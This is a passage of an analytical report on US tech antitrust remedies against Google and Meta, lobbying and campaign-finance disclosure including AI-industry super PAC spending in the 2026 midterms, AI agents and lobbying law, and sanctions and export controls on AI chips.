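Mehta's order still allows Google to pay for default placement, but its partners must be free to change the default every year. Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some search index data, along with some data about users' searches. It must also supply them with search results and text ads for five years. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year and for a falling share after that, so it has a reason to build its own search engine. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete in search. According to PPC Land's *google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, the order lasts six years and took effect 180 days after the judgment.

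In September 2025 Mehta refused to order two stronger measures, a forced sale of Chrome and a ban on payments for default placement. On Chrome he followed the reasoning from the Microsoft case that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the company's conduct caused its monopoly. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly. He considered the evidence for this stronger than it had been against Microsoft, but not strong enough to justify a forced sale. The government has not appealed that part of the ruling.

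He allowed the payments for different reasons. He thought a ban might hurt Google's partners and, through them, consumers, and although he couldn't be certain of this, he considered the risk reason enough. He accepted that a ban might also stimulate competition, and that without one, partners would be inclined to stay with Google because it could pay more. But he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than the older search engines were, which made continued payments "more palatable". He is prepared to reconsider if competition doesn't recover.

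The Department of Justice argues on appeal that the law required Mehta to decide first what would restore competition, and to consider harm to others only when choosing between remedies that would work. That criticism has some force, because an order that lets Google keep outbidding everyone may preserve much of what it gained illegally. But Mehta's worry about partners was plausible. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gets most of its income from Google, and losing an independent browser would run against the purpose of an antitrust case.

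### Google ad tech

The second Google case concerned the tools that website publishers use to sell advertising space. Publishers manage their space with a program called an ad server, and an ad exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owned the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together by requiring publishers to use DFP if they wanted full access to AdX.

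The government asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and, if necessary, most of DFP. She refused on 2 September 2026, and her full opinion became public two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account, sets out her reasons. She thought a sale would be too complex and that orders about data and compatibility could do the same job. She agreed with Google that courts don't order break-ups in tying cases. She also objected that the government had not secured a buyer, and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

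The objection about the buyer is the least convincing of these, since companies seldom commit to a purchase before examining it, as potential buyers told the court. Complexity is a more serious problem, because Google's products share much of their technology, whereas AT&T's local companies could operate separately from the start. But Google's ad tech business grew out of its purchase of DoubleClick, so the appeals court's remark in the Microsoft case about companies formed by mergers protects Google less than it protected Microsoft.

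Brinkema ordered Google to make AdX and DFP work with competing products, and to stop AdWords, its tool for buying advertisements, from favouring AdX and DFP. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise compliance for six years; the government had wanted fifteen. PubMatic, a competitor, expects the order to open the market for the first time in about fifteen years. But the Department of Justice had warned the court against "competition-by-decree", in which judges and officials have to keep making a company act against its own interests. According to Montoya, the department had also presented evidence that when Google abandoned a policy, it tended to replace it with another that had a similar effect. The European Commission thinks only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two positions.

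Vaheesan thinks both judges were too lenient. He cites a 1961 decision in which the Supreme Court called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy and said that hardship to the defendant is no reason to withhold relief the government needs. But that decision made the chemical company du Pont give up its shares in General Motors, which was much simpler than separating two pieces of software. Still, the recent rulings should worry anyone who relies on antitrust to restrain AI developers, because both judges treated AI as a possible source of new competition and therefore as a reason for caution. Judges can always find such a reason in a fast-changing industry, and Google is itself one of the leading AI developers.

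### FTC v. Meta

Changes in the market decided the Meta case. The FTC sued in December 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which it had allowed at the time. It argued that Facebook had bought the two companies because they might become dangerous competitors. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as Facebook's only sizable competitor.

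Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Facebook (now Meta) in 2021 because the agency had not adequately supported its claim about the company's market share. The FTC filed a new version, and the trial began in April 2025. By then, only about 17 percent of the time people spent on Facebook, and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram, went to posts from friends. Much of the rest went to videos from strangers, which they could also watch on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that when one of these services was unavailable, as TikTok was after India banned it, many users switched to another. He therefore included TikTok and YouTube in Meta's market, which made Meta's share too low for a monopoly.

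The FTC wanted an order governing the future, so Boasberg required it to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. He did not have to decide whether Meta had been a monopolist in 2012 or 2020. On this reading of the law, a company can buy a potential rival, benefit from the purchase for a decade and then win in court because the market has changed. But TikTok's success may also show that the FTC overestimated how durable Meta's power was. A break-up would then have solved a problem that was already shrinking, though nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become.

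### Appeals and pending trials

All three cases are now on appeal. In the search case, Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and the government followed in February (Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026)). Google maintains that people use its search engine because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it for its quality (Google vice president Mulholland's *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026)). The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want Google banned from paying to be the default search engine, because otherwise, they say, it can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

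Both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its brief on 21 October. Meanwhile, the two sides are back in the trial court, arguing about what the existing order requires (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

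Google has also appealed in the ad tech case. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported in September that the Justice Department praised the order but left open whether it would appeal the refusal to break up the business. Newspaper companies and other publishers are also suing Google in New York, relying on the government's win. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* describes their attempt to stop Google from postponing that trial until its appeal is over. After a government win, private suits like these can be expensive for the losing company even when the remedy in the government's case is mild. The FTC appealed in the Meta case in January 2026.

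Two more cases have yet to reach trial. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that the company punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pushes them into paying for its delivery service. The judge set the trial for February 2027. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that its restrictions make it harder to switch from the iPhone, and in June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case. The government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

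### Studies of past remedies

The economist Robert Crandall is the best-known sceptic about whether break-ups do much good. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), he reviewed the major cases in which the government had obtained a structural remedy, from Standard Oil and American Tobacco to AT&T, and found little sign that competition or output had increased or prices had fallen afterwards. AT&T was his one real exception, and he thought that a rule giving all long-distance companies equal access to local networks would have achieved the same result at lower cost.

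Financial evidence from 1911 supports the same conclusion. In *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting* (1977), Malcolm Burns studied share prices around the break-ups of the oil and tobacco trusts. The shares should have lost value if investors expected real competition, but he found no convincing sign of a fall. Share prices reflect only what investors expected, and those expectations may have been wrong over a longer period.

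William Comanor and F. M. Scherer took that longer view in *Rewriting History* (1995), comparing Standard Oil with U.S. Steel, which won its antitrust case in 1920 and stayed whole. Standard's successors eventually became vigorous competitors, while U.S. Steel declined slowly and made the American steel industry much less competitive as it did. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't establish much, because it covers only two companies and oil and steel differed in so many other ways.

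The best recent evidence concerns innovation. An earlier case against AT&T ended in 1956 with an order to license all its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), compared inventions that built on these patents with similar inventions that built on other companies' patents. Innovation rose for years in other industries, but the free patents made no measurable difference in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that telecommunications patenting increased after the 1984 break-up, mainly because of companies outside the old AT&T system.

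These results are more consistent than the dispute over Crandall's review might suggest. A remedy does little if the dominant company keeps control of something its competitors need, and the 1911 decree left the oil companies with the same owners and separate territories. AT&T lost control of the local networks, and competitors came in. However, the sample is tiny, and nobody can observe how the same industry would have developed without the break-up. The studies also can't show whether the Google orders will work, because those orders try to give competitors access without changing who owns the products, which is close to what Crandall thought would have been enough for AT&T.

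### Whether a pending case restrains a company

Studies of remedies miss any effect a case has before the judge rules. Jonathan Baker made a version of this objection in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* (2003), a reply to later work by Crandall and Clifford Winston. He argued that much of the benefit of antitrust comes from companies avoiding conduct that could get them sued. If a pending case also deters companies, antitrust begins to check their power during the investigation, years before the remedy.

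Tim Wu argues in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2019) that the government's antitrust case against IBM helped independent software companies. IBM used to include software and support in the price of its computers, so these companies had to compete with something customers regarded as free. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would price much of its software and services separately. An independent software industry grew up in the following years. Wu also thinks the case made IBM more cautious when it launched its personal computer in 1981. IBM bought the operating system from Microsoft and did not stop Microsoft from selling it to others.

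The evidence on software is fairly good. IBM began planning the change shortly before the suit, while the Justice Department was investigating, and participants later recalled that the company's lawyers saw the old pricing as a legal danger. But software was also becoming expensive to produce, so IBM had a commercial reason to charge for it. The suit probably affected the timing of the change but may not have been necessary for it. The evidence on the personal computer is weaker, because the team that built it had about a year and buying parts from outside was the quickest way to finish.

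For Microsoft, the claim is that the trial deterred it from doing to Google what it had done to Netscape. In the early 2000s nearly everyone reached Google through Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have made Google harder to use. Bill Gates gave some support to the idea that the case mattered when he said in 2019 that, without it, people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Android. But he was describing distraction rather than fear of breaking the law, and he had an obvious interest in blaming the government for a commercial failure. Microsoft may also have left Google alone because it underestimated search. More concrete evidence comes from 2007, when Google complained that Windows Vista hampered its program for searching a computer's files, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista. By then, however, Microsoft was already under a court order.

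Other evidence counts against the idea. Microsoft campaigned against Netscape while under a 1995 order from an earlier antitrust case. Google kept paying for exclusive defaults after the government sued in October 2020, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2022. The Department of Justice says Google also kept destroying employees' internal messages for several years after it had a legal duty to preserve them. An approaching ruling seems to have had more effect. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that Google's executives repeatedly offered new concessions while testifying about remedies in the ad tech case, though the department is describing its own success.

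A pending case therefore seems to restrain a company mainly when its managers believe they might lose something important. IBM's managers in 1969 could remember the government's earlier victories, but managers who have watched Google keep both Chrome and AdX have less reason to be afraid.

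## Lobbying disclosure and campaign-finance rules

Competition law does not stop a company from using its revenue to gain political influence. US law caps what people may give to candidates, but it does not cap lobbying or independent election spending, so the main check on these is public reporting.

### What lobbyists have to report

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation must register with Congress once one of its employees qualifies as a lobbyist. According to Inside Political Law (2025), a law firm's blog, an employee qualifies after making at least two lobbying contacts and, in some three-month period, spending at least 20 percent of their working time for the organisation on lobbying. Lobbying contacts are communications with members of Congress, their staff or senior officials about matters such as bills, regulations and contracts. The organisation must register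 within 45 days, a period that can begin with the employee's second contact, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) explains. Organisations that spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying don't have to register.

Registered organisations then file a report every quarter, due twenty days after the quarter ends. The report lists the lobbyists' names, the bills and issues they worked on, the agencies or chambers they approached, and the organisation's rounded total spending on lobbying. It does not have to identify the officials they met or explain what they asked for. Meta reported spending about $24 million in 2024, but its reports do not show which senators the company talked to or what changes it wanted in a bill.

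The 20 percent threshold is easy to stay under, because a well-connected person can be very useful to a client in a few hours a month. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, advised companies with business before Congress for about a decade before he registered as a lobbyist in 2016. This was apparently lawful.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is stricter than the general lobbying law. Anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States at the request of a foreign government, party or company must register with the Justice Department within ten days, however few contacts or hours the work involves. But lobbyists for foreign companies can often register under the general lobbying law instead. In February 2025 the attorney general also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the 1938 act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

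### Limits on gifts but not on spending

In the 2026 elections an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies can't give to federal candidates. In the 1970s Congress tried to cap campaign spending too, but the Supreme Court struck down those caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Court upheld the limits on contributions because a large gift might be part of a corrupt bargain. It treated spending as speech, and thought independent spending was less useful for such a bargain because the candidate had no say in it.

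*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the protection of independent political spending to companies and unions. A federal appeals court then made super PACs possible by reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations to groups that only spend independently.

The weak point in the reasoning is that candidates can be grateful for help they didn't arrange. But eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules in *Citizens United*, and Justice Kennedy's majority opinion expected the internet to make disclosure prompt enough for shareholders and voters to hold companies and politicians to account. How well disclosure works depends on the route the money takes.

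### One donation through a super PAC

In the second half of 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president and investors finance. The public learned the amount on 30 January 2026 from the filing covered in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Super PACs need to report only twice in a year without a federal election, so a gift made in August can stay undisclosed for five months.

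Leading the Future passes much of its money to two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each got $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission had spent about $372,000 earlier in the year to air the "MAGA warrior" advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas.

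The advertisement had to name American Mission as its sponsor. American Mission also had to report large spending within 48 hours, or within 24 hours during the last twenty days before the vote. Neither requirement gave voters Andreessen's name. To find it, a voter would have had to look up American Mission's donors, see Leading the Future among them, and then look up that committee's donors. This was probably possible before the March primary, so the disclosure system worked fairly well, but few voters will go to so much trouble.

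The spending is harder to trace. Super PACs have to report whom they pay, and in May 2026 Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding their payees behind shell companies, in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that over 90 percent of their spending allegedly went through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. The Federal Election Commission can't rule on the complaint until it has a quorum again.

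A donor can avoid disclosure before the vote by giving late. The last regular report before a general election covers gifts only up to the twentieth day before the election. If Andreessen had given his money on 15 October 2026, the report naming him would have been due on 3 December, a month after the election. Campaign Legal Center found 65 "pop-up" super PACs that used such timing in the 2026 cycle and spent about $80 million. One of them, Lead Left, registered in April and began advertising in May for far-left candidates in two Democratic primaries. On 20 June, after both votes, it reported that all its money came from a Republican-aligned committee, which presumably wanted weaker opponents in November.

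### One donation through a nonprofit

A donor who wants more privacy can give to a nonprofit, which then gives to a super PAC. Ten days after incorporating, the nonprofit Alaska Headwaters contributed $1.4 million to Forward Alaska, a super PAC supporting Mary Peltola's Senate campaign. Over the next six weeks, the nonprofit gave it another $777,915 in money and services. These figures come from *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*, in which the watchdog group CREW describes its complaint to the Federal Election Commission.

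The super PAC's reports show the public only the name Alaska Headwaters. The nonprofit probably won't have to file its 2026 tax return until May 2027, and it can ask for six more months. Even then, the public version will show how much money the nonprofit received but not who gave it.

Federal law forbids people to give money in someone else's name, and CREW suspects that happened here. The suspicion is reasonable, since the nonprofit had no visible activity that could have raised $1.4 million in ten days. But nobody has ruled on the complaint, and an older nonprofit that had done other work would be much harder to accuse.

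The campaign for stricter AI rules also depended on a nonprofit, Public First Action. It gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that supports Democrats, Axios found. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors. The public knows about Anthropic's first $20 million to the group because Anthropic disclosed it, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

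Sledge notes that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. That condition may have little effect, because a nonprofit can use restricted money for its other work and spend more of its unrestricted money on campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, but Transformer points out that the nonprofit isn't the group's main tool for influencing elections.

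### Britain's spending caps

Britain caps election spending as well as requiring disclosure. A party that contests every seat in Great Britain may spend about £34 million in the year before a general election, and the limit for an outside group is under £1 million. Neither may buy political advertisements on television or radio. The two AI networks spent roughly half the British party limit on a single New York primary.

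British law has long let donors give parties as much as they like. In 2025 the investor Christopher Harborne gave Reform UK £9 million, a record for a living donor. The law does cap campaign spending, but the caps depend on enforcement after the event. Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, overspent by almost £450,000 in the 2016 referendum. The Electoral Commission fined it £61,000, mainly for this, but not until July 2018, when Britain was already negotiating its departure.

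### What political money buys

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out that if political money were a very good investment, companies would be expected to spend far more on it. Around 2000, defence companies and their employees gave between $10 million and $15 million to federal campaigns in an election cycle, while the government bought more than $130 billion of goods a year from the industry. The three also reviewed about forty studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work in the wrong direction. They concluded that most donors give in order to take part in politics, much as they might spend money on a hobby.

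Even after *Citizens United*, it is still a puzzle why there is so little money in US politics. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts outside spending on the 2026 congressional races at $3.69 billion, which Anthropic now takes in about every twenty days. But the 2003 study mostly concerned contributions to candidates, which the law limits, and companies generally spend much more on lobbying.

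Estimates of the return on lobbying vary widely. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return on Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), studied a 2004 law that briefly let multinationals bring foreign profits home at a very low tax rate. The 93 companies in their lobbying sample spent $283 million and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for each dollar spent. This calculation attributes the entire tax cut to lobbying, although Congress might have passed some of it anyway, and it leaves out lobbying campaigns that failed.

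Karam Kang dealt with both problems better in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). She took all the federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, including proposals that failed, and used a model to estimate how lobbying changed its chances of becoming law. The change was very small, but the stakes were so large that the average return on lobbying was over 130 percent.

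Campaign donations may also help donors get meetings with senior officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a field experiment with 191 congressional offices. A political organisation asked each office to meet some of its local members who had donated to campaigns, but told only a randomly chosen subset of offices that they were donors. The member of Congress or chief of staff attended a meeting in 12.5 percent of the offices told about the donations and 2.4 percent of the others. Random assignment makes this unusually clean evidence, but the percentages represent only about a dozen meetings. The experiment also didn't measure whether a meeting changed anyone's vote.

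In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Support from people at the 90th percentile of income and support from interest groups both predicted adoption. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both, the views of people on median incomes made almost no difference.

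Critics think this result exaggerates the power of the rich. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time. Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's model could badly underestimate the influence of ordinary citizens. Gilens and Page replied that counting wins gives trivial disagreements the same weight as serious ones, and that the affluent do better when the gap in opinion is wide. Their study can't isolate the effect of money, because affluent people also vote more and have more in common with legislators.

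*Citizens United* provided a better test, because it overturned bans on independent corporate spending in about half the states. Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines compared these states with the rest in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (2021). The states that lost their bans then adopted more policies that favoured companies. The researchers found no such shift on issues of little interest to companies, so a general move to the right is a less likely explanation.

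An AI developer can expect some return from political spending, though perhaps more from influencing the details of a bill than the result of an election. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, but lose much of this advantage once voters pay attention.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

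Information about donors can make an advertisement less persuasive. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an outside group's attack on a candidate. Participants who also saw information about the group's donors supported the candidate more. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) that advertisements from unknown groups worked better than candidates' own, and that donor information reduced this advantage.

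Both experiments showed people the information directly. Real voters would have to look for it, so the effects are probably smaller in practice unless journalists or rival candidates publicise the donors.

There is less evidence about politicians. In the 1970s the Federal Election Commission audited some randomly chosen House candidates. Abby Wood and Christian Grose studied these audits in *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators' Election Outcomes and Behavior* (2022) and found that audits exposing violations hurt incumbents at the next election. In 1979 Congress took away the commission's power to conduct random audits.

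### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI political network Leading the Future has announced more fundraising than public filings show. It told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PACs' federal filings for that period came to $50.8 million. By April 2026 the network had announced a total of more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), while a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed shows $80.8 million in reported receipts. Undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit arm could explain much of the gap, and some of it may be pledges. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that he no longer planned to give a second $25 million (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

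Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's second $20 million came after that. Meta concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on them through its own committees. In federal races, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That is about 2 percent of all outside spending on Congress.

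The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, so the result did little to advance Leading the Future's policy goals.

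Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin credits the backlash for Bores's rise. But Calvin shares Bores's politics, and $15 million of advertising supporting Bores could also explain much of the rise.

The attack may have been a warning to other candidates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an observer who thinks sending such a message was a major aim of the super PACs. If so, nobody can fully measure its effect, because the politicians who decided to keep quiet can't be counted. It didn't deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who made AI companies' political money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

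Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI committees took as their model, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the safe races from the close ones and found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed 74 certain winners and tossed a coin in the other 18 races would expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90 percent, which is one fewer than Fairshake's 84.

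Leading the Future followed a similar strategy in November. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its win rate would have been high whether or not its advertisements worked. Stan reports that in its biggest competitive race, it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

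White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with results. The losing sides had received $74.7 million and the winning sides $28.3 million. But $64 million of the losing money was crypto's spending in Ohio, so the totals are weak evidence about AI money. The AI networks also disagree with each other. In Colorado, for example, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost.

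Neither these defeats nor a high win rate can prove whether the money had an effect. Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina that night, and most of the losing candidates with industry support were Republicans. These candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. Still, the donors seem disappointed. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Disclosure probably contributed to that outcome, because opponents who know where money comes from can campaign against it, and voters can then learn about it without reading a filing.

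### Lobbying by AI agents

An AI agent can draft an amendment to a bill, identify the congressional aide handling it and send them a tailored email. The email is probably a lobbying contact, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers electronic messages on behalf of a client. But the organisation running the agent might have nothing to report, because it has to register only if it has a lobbyist. The act, as published by GovInfo, defines both lobbyists and employees as individuals. Its test of whether someone spends at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying also makes little sense for an AI agent, which has no working time in the ordinary sense. An organisation whose only lobbying was ten thousand emails from an AI agent would apparently have no duty to register.

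A more immediate problem is that AI saves human lobbyists time. Suppose a vice president spends a quarter of her working hours on lobbying, mostly on research and drafting. If AI does the research and drafting, she might spend only a tenth of her hours making the same calls to officials, and she would no longer count as a lobbyist.

Large AI developers couldn't avoid registration this way, because they employ many human lobbyists. Once registered, they should probably include the cost of research and drafting done by AI in their quarterly totals, since preparation for a contact counts as lobbying under the act. But organisations round those totals to the nearest $10,000, and thousands of AI-written emails might cost much less than that, which would make reported spending a poor guide to how much lobbying a company does.

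The foreign-agent law has a smaller gap because it covers companies as well as individuals and has no time test. A firm that used AI agents to lobby for a foreign government would have to register. The law would fail only if nobody could identify a person or firm behind the agents.

Congress could change the time and contact thresholds, one of the options listed in the Congressional Research Service report *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*. Dropping the 20 percent rule would bring the vice president back under the disclosure rules. To cover the AI agent, Congress would also have to count contacts made on an organisation's behalf regardless of who or what makes them. It would then need a minimum for volume or spending, or a small charity that used a chatbot to write two letters might have to register.

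The lobbying law does not cover public comments on proposed regulations if they respond to an official notice. People have already used automation to submit such comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality used simple software to submit 7.7 million.

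Language models make such comments harder to spot because each one can be worded differently. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a student, described sending 1,001 machine-written comments about an Idaho health-care proposal to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People who tried to tell the machine-written comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss later withdrew his submissions. For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. The legislators answered emails written by the AI model GPT-3 almost as often as those written by students.

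In 2025, southern California's regional air-quality agency proposed rules to reduce pollution from gas heaters. It received more than 20,000 objections through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2026. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written anything. The agency's board rejected the rules, though it is unclear how much the comments influenced the decision. Federal agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than their number, which limits the effect of mass campaigns, but a local board may find it harder to set the number aside.

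## Sanctions and emergency orders

Campaign-finance penalties often come long after the election they concern. Financial sanctions, by contrast, can take effect the day a government announces them, because officials freeze the target's assets before any court hearing.

### How an asset freeze works

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then signs an order describing the people whose property the government may freeze, such as those who work in a particular part of the Russian economy. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) chooses the names. Its staff collect evidence, some of it classified, and consult other departments. OFAC then publishes each name with details such as a date of birth or passport number. Targets usually get no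 warning, because they could use it to move their money.

The freeze covers whatever the target owns in the United States or keeps with an American person or company. The target remains the owner, but a listed businessman can't sell his Miami flat or collect rent on it without a licence from OFAC. Banks carry out most of the freeze. They check customers and payments against the list, move frozen money into separate accounts that earn interest, and report the frozen money to OFAC within ten business days. A bank that lets a forbidden payment through may owe twice the value of the payment, or more, even if it made an honest mistake. Many banks therefore turn away anyone who looks risky. Foreign banks tend to comply as well, because they need American banks to handle dollar payments.

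A rich target may own hundreds of companies, and OFAC could not list them all. Its half-ownership rule therefore extends the freeze to any entity in which listed persons together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the freeze covers both, although his economic interest in B is only 25 percent. But if he owned 49 percent of each of a hundred companies and ran them through loyal directors, the rule would cover none of them, and OFAC would have to list them by name. European and British sanctions close this gap by also covering companies that a listed person controls, but they are harder for banks to apply because a share register doesn't show control.

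In April 2018 OFAC listed the Russian industrialist Oleg Deripaska and En+, the holding company through which he controlled the aluminium producer Rusal, and the price of aluminium jumped. In January 2019 OFAC released En+ and Rusal, after Deripaska had cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent and accepted a board with a majority of independent directors. Deripaska stayed on the list. In nine months the sanction achieved something close to a structural remedy, although critics in Congress thought he kept influence through friendly shareholders. Officials released the companies partly because they wanted to end the disruption to aluminium buyers.

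The rule depends on somebody owning the target. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not sanction part of Tornado Cash, software for concealing cryptocurrency transfers, because nobody owned that part.

### Export controls

An asset freeze cuts an actor off from what it already has, while an export control is meant to stop it from acquiring a capability. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence, depending on where they are going, who will use them and for what. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are well suited to export controls because very few companies can make the best ones.

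The bureau has had to define its targets by headquarters and ownership as well as location. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the licence requirement follows a company's headquarters, so the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it operates. In September 2025 the bureau also adopted OFAC's half-ownership rule to extend some restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that change until 9 November 2026.

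Chinese developers could still use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government thus took about four years to address an obvious way round its original controls. The new rule may slow some Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

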